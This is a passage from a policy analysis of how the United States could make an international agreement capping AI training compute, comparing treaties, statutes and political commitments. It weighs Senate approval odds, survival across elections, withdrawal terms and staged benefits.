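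The second model also shows that an agreement's survival depends mainly on what the other political party thinks of it. The legal form matters to the extent that it makes a hostile president less likely to withdraw. For instance, if a statute kept the cap in place at home, American companies would gain nothing from withdrawing, so the president would have one less reason to do it.

The model leaves out exits caused by China, by cheating, or by a president turning against an agreement that he or his party made. Survival would therefore be somewhat lower than the model's estimates. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and over five elections the same probabilities give survival chances of only 8 and 44 percent.

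### The chance of getting approval

A treaty's durability is never tested if the Senate rejects it. In October 1999 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, needed 67 Senate votes and received 48, with 51 against. Only four Republicans supported it, according to USIS Washington File's *Congressional Report, Wednesday, October 13* (1999). Leading members of both parties had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but their talks collapsed that day. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, called the treaty the first arms control agreement negotiated by the executive branch that the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age.

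The disability convention came closer in December 2012, when senators voted 61 to 38 in favour, short of the 66 votes it needed with 99 senators present. All 38 votes against it came from Republicans, as Shah (2012) reported in *Ratification of Treaty on Rights of Persons With Disabilities Fails*. George W. Bush's administration had negotiated the convention, and Bob Dole, a former Republican Senate leader, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it, according to PolitiFact's *38 Republicans vote against ratification*.

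These two defeats show that a treaty can fail when most of one party opposes it, even if its supporters believe it would hardly change American law. But the Senate approved New START and the Kigali Amendment with a few votes to spare, so the defeats do not establish how likely it would be to approve an AI treaty.

The forms can be compared by multiplying each one's chance of approval by its chance of survival. Suppose, again for illustration, that a treaty would have a 72 percent chance of surviving two elections, and that a political commitment, which needs no approval, would have a 36 percent chance.

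| Chance that the Senate approves the treaty | Chance that the treaty is in force after two elections | Chance for the political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 36% | 36% |
| 75% | 54% | 36% |

On these numbers, the treaty is the better choice only if the Senate is more likely than not to approve it. If the gap in survival were as small as in the first illustration, 95 percent against 85, the treaty would need about an 89 percent chance of approval to be a better choice than an executive agreement that needed no new vote.

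This comparison probably makes the treaty look too good, because it attributes the whole difference between 36 and 72 percent to the legal form, when support in both parties might explain much of it. On the other hand, the calculation counts a defeat in the Senate as the end of the promise. After the 1999 vote, President Clinton pledged to continue the American moratorium on nuclear testing. A president could also keep an AI cap as a political commitment after losing a vote, although China would have seen how many senators opposed it.

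A congressional-executive agreement could succeed in some cases where a treaty would fail. The 61 senators who supported the disability convention could have ended debate on an ordinary bill, unlike the 48 who supported the test ban, but the House would also have had to pass the bill.

Getting the Senate's consent can also take years. The United States signed the test ban in September 1996, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*, and the disability convention in 2009, and the Senate voted on each more than three years later. An AI treaty that waited that long could face a presidential election before it took effect, and by then its cap might be out of date.

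### Why governments might want a looser agreement

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the MIRI cap five years into the agreement would produce a model that would have needed about 240 times as much computing power at the start. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If the research limits worked imperfectly, the cap would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

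Even a complete halt to progress could become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which the two leading AI powers stop training better models but keep acquiring computing power. The later a country secretly resumed work, the more chips it would have and the less time it could need to match the best existing models. In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins, but fewer than six after two years. That leaves the leading country less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring.

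After 18.9 months in the example, that monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan assumed the values that each country places on winning and on avoiding a catastrophe, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it gives governments a reason to review the terms well before Finke's five years are over.

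Rigid terms may also discourage governments from joining. Finke expects governments to change their views on AI faster than on most other subjects, so they will want to be able to leave. A government that could not leave lawfully might break the agreement instead, and in his scenario it would risk little except its reputation. Koremenos made the related point that coffee-exporting countries could accept quotas because the quotas would expire.

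Senators would find MIRI's conditions for leaving especially hard to accept, because they would be agreeing that the United States must give up or disable nearly all its large AI clusters if it ever withdrew. This requirement might do more to deter senators from approving the agreement than to deter presidents from leaving it, since a president determined to leave could ignore it unless other countries were willing to use force. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These would be more effective after signing but probably even harder to get approved.

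Easy exit also has drawbacks. China would have reason to offer less for an American promise that could end in four months. Finke warns that companies expecting a fixed-term agreement to end could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could concentrate on the renewal decision. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might still be too short.

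Governments can make the cap easy to change without making the agreement easy to leave. The MIRI draft would let a technical body revise the thresholds, though a council, at first made up of the United States and China, could veto the changes. All members would also review the agreement every three years. To make the changes bind American companies, Congress could let an agency lower the cap by regulation as algorithms improve but require a new statute to raise it, so that a president could not weaken the cap without Congress.

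### Terms that would help in any form

A longer notice period would give more incoming presidents a chance to keep the agreement. With two years' notice, a president would have to give notice in the first half of a term to leave before it ended. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice and barred withdrawal for about 14 years. But Finke reports that several members violated the treaty before Japan gave notice, so these terms did not ensure compliance. Even in a political commitment, ignoring the notice period would at least be a visible breach.

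Longer notice would leave countries exposed to the fast-moving outsider that Finke worries about. The United States and China could deal with that danger separately, by letting their council raise the cap quickly if inspectors found that an outsider was about to exceed it. They could then respond without leaving the agreement.

Delivering benefits in stages would give later presidents more to lose by leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 20 units to the United States, and that a new president who takes office after three years sees a gain of 10 units from leaving. If all the benefits arrived in the first year, the president gives up nothing by leaving. If they arrive at 2 units a year for ten years, leaving gives up the remaining 14, which is more than the 10 gained, so the president does better to stay.

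Benefits meant to prevent withdrawal must go to the country whose exit the other side fears. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and accepts most of the inspections. In return, China might receive access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Delivering these benefits gradually would give China a reason to stay, but it would do little to keep an American president from withdrawing. The United States would need continuing benefits of its own, such as regular inspections in China.

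How each benefit is delivered also matters. If the United States gave China copies of its models, China would still have them after the United States left the agreement. If China could use the models only on American servers, the United States could cut off access when it left. Copies would protect China better, but once China had them, it would have less reason to keep its own promises.

The two governments could also introduce the commitments gradually. Scher and colleagues outline one path in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information, later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate the cap. A president could make the first promises as political commitments, then ask Congress for a statute or a treaty vote once the exchanges had a track record. An election might end the process before then, but the country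 would have lost less than if it had waited for a full treaty.

Bipartisan negotiation could make the largest difference, because it might reduce the chance that a president from the other party leaves the agreement. In the second illustration, cutting that chance from 0.8 to 0.3 doubles survival even if the legal form stays the same. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that Congress can set negotiating objectives in advance and offer a fast-track vote if the president meets its requirements, as it often has for trade. Non-binding recommendations from Congress also helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty. A fast-track law for AI would let both parties shape the cap before talks with China began, and could prevent another three-year wait for a vote.

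The disability convention shows that prominent supporters can achieve little if the senators who must vote are unconvinced. A president negotiating a cap on AI training would need to involve senators from the other party, and preferably its likely presidential candidates, early enough for them to change the text.
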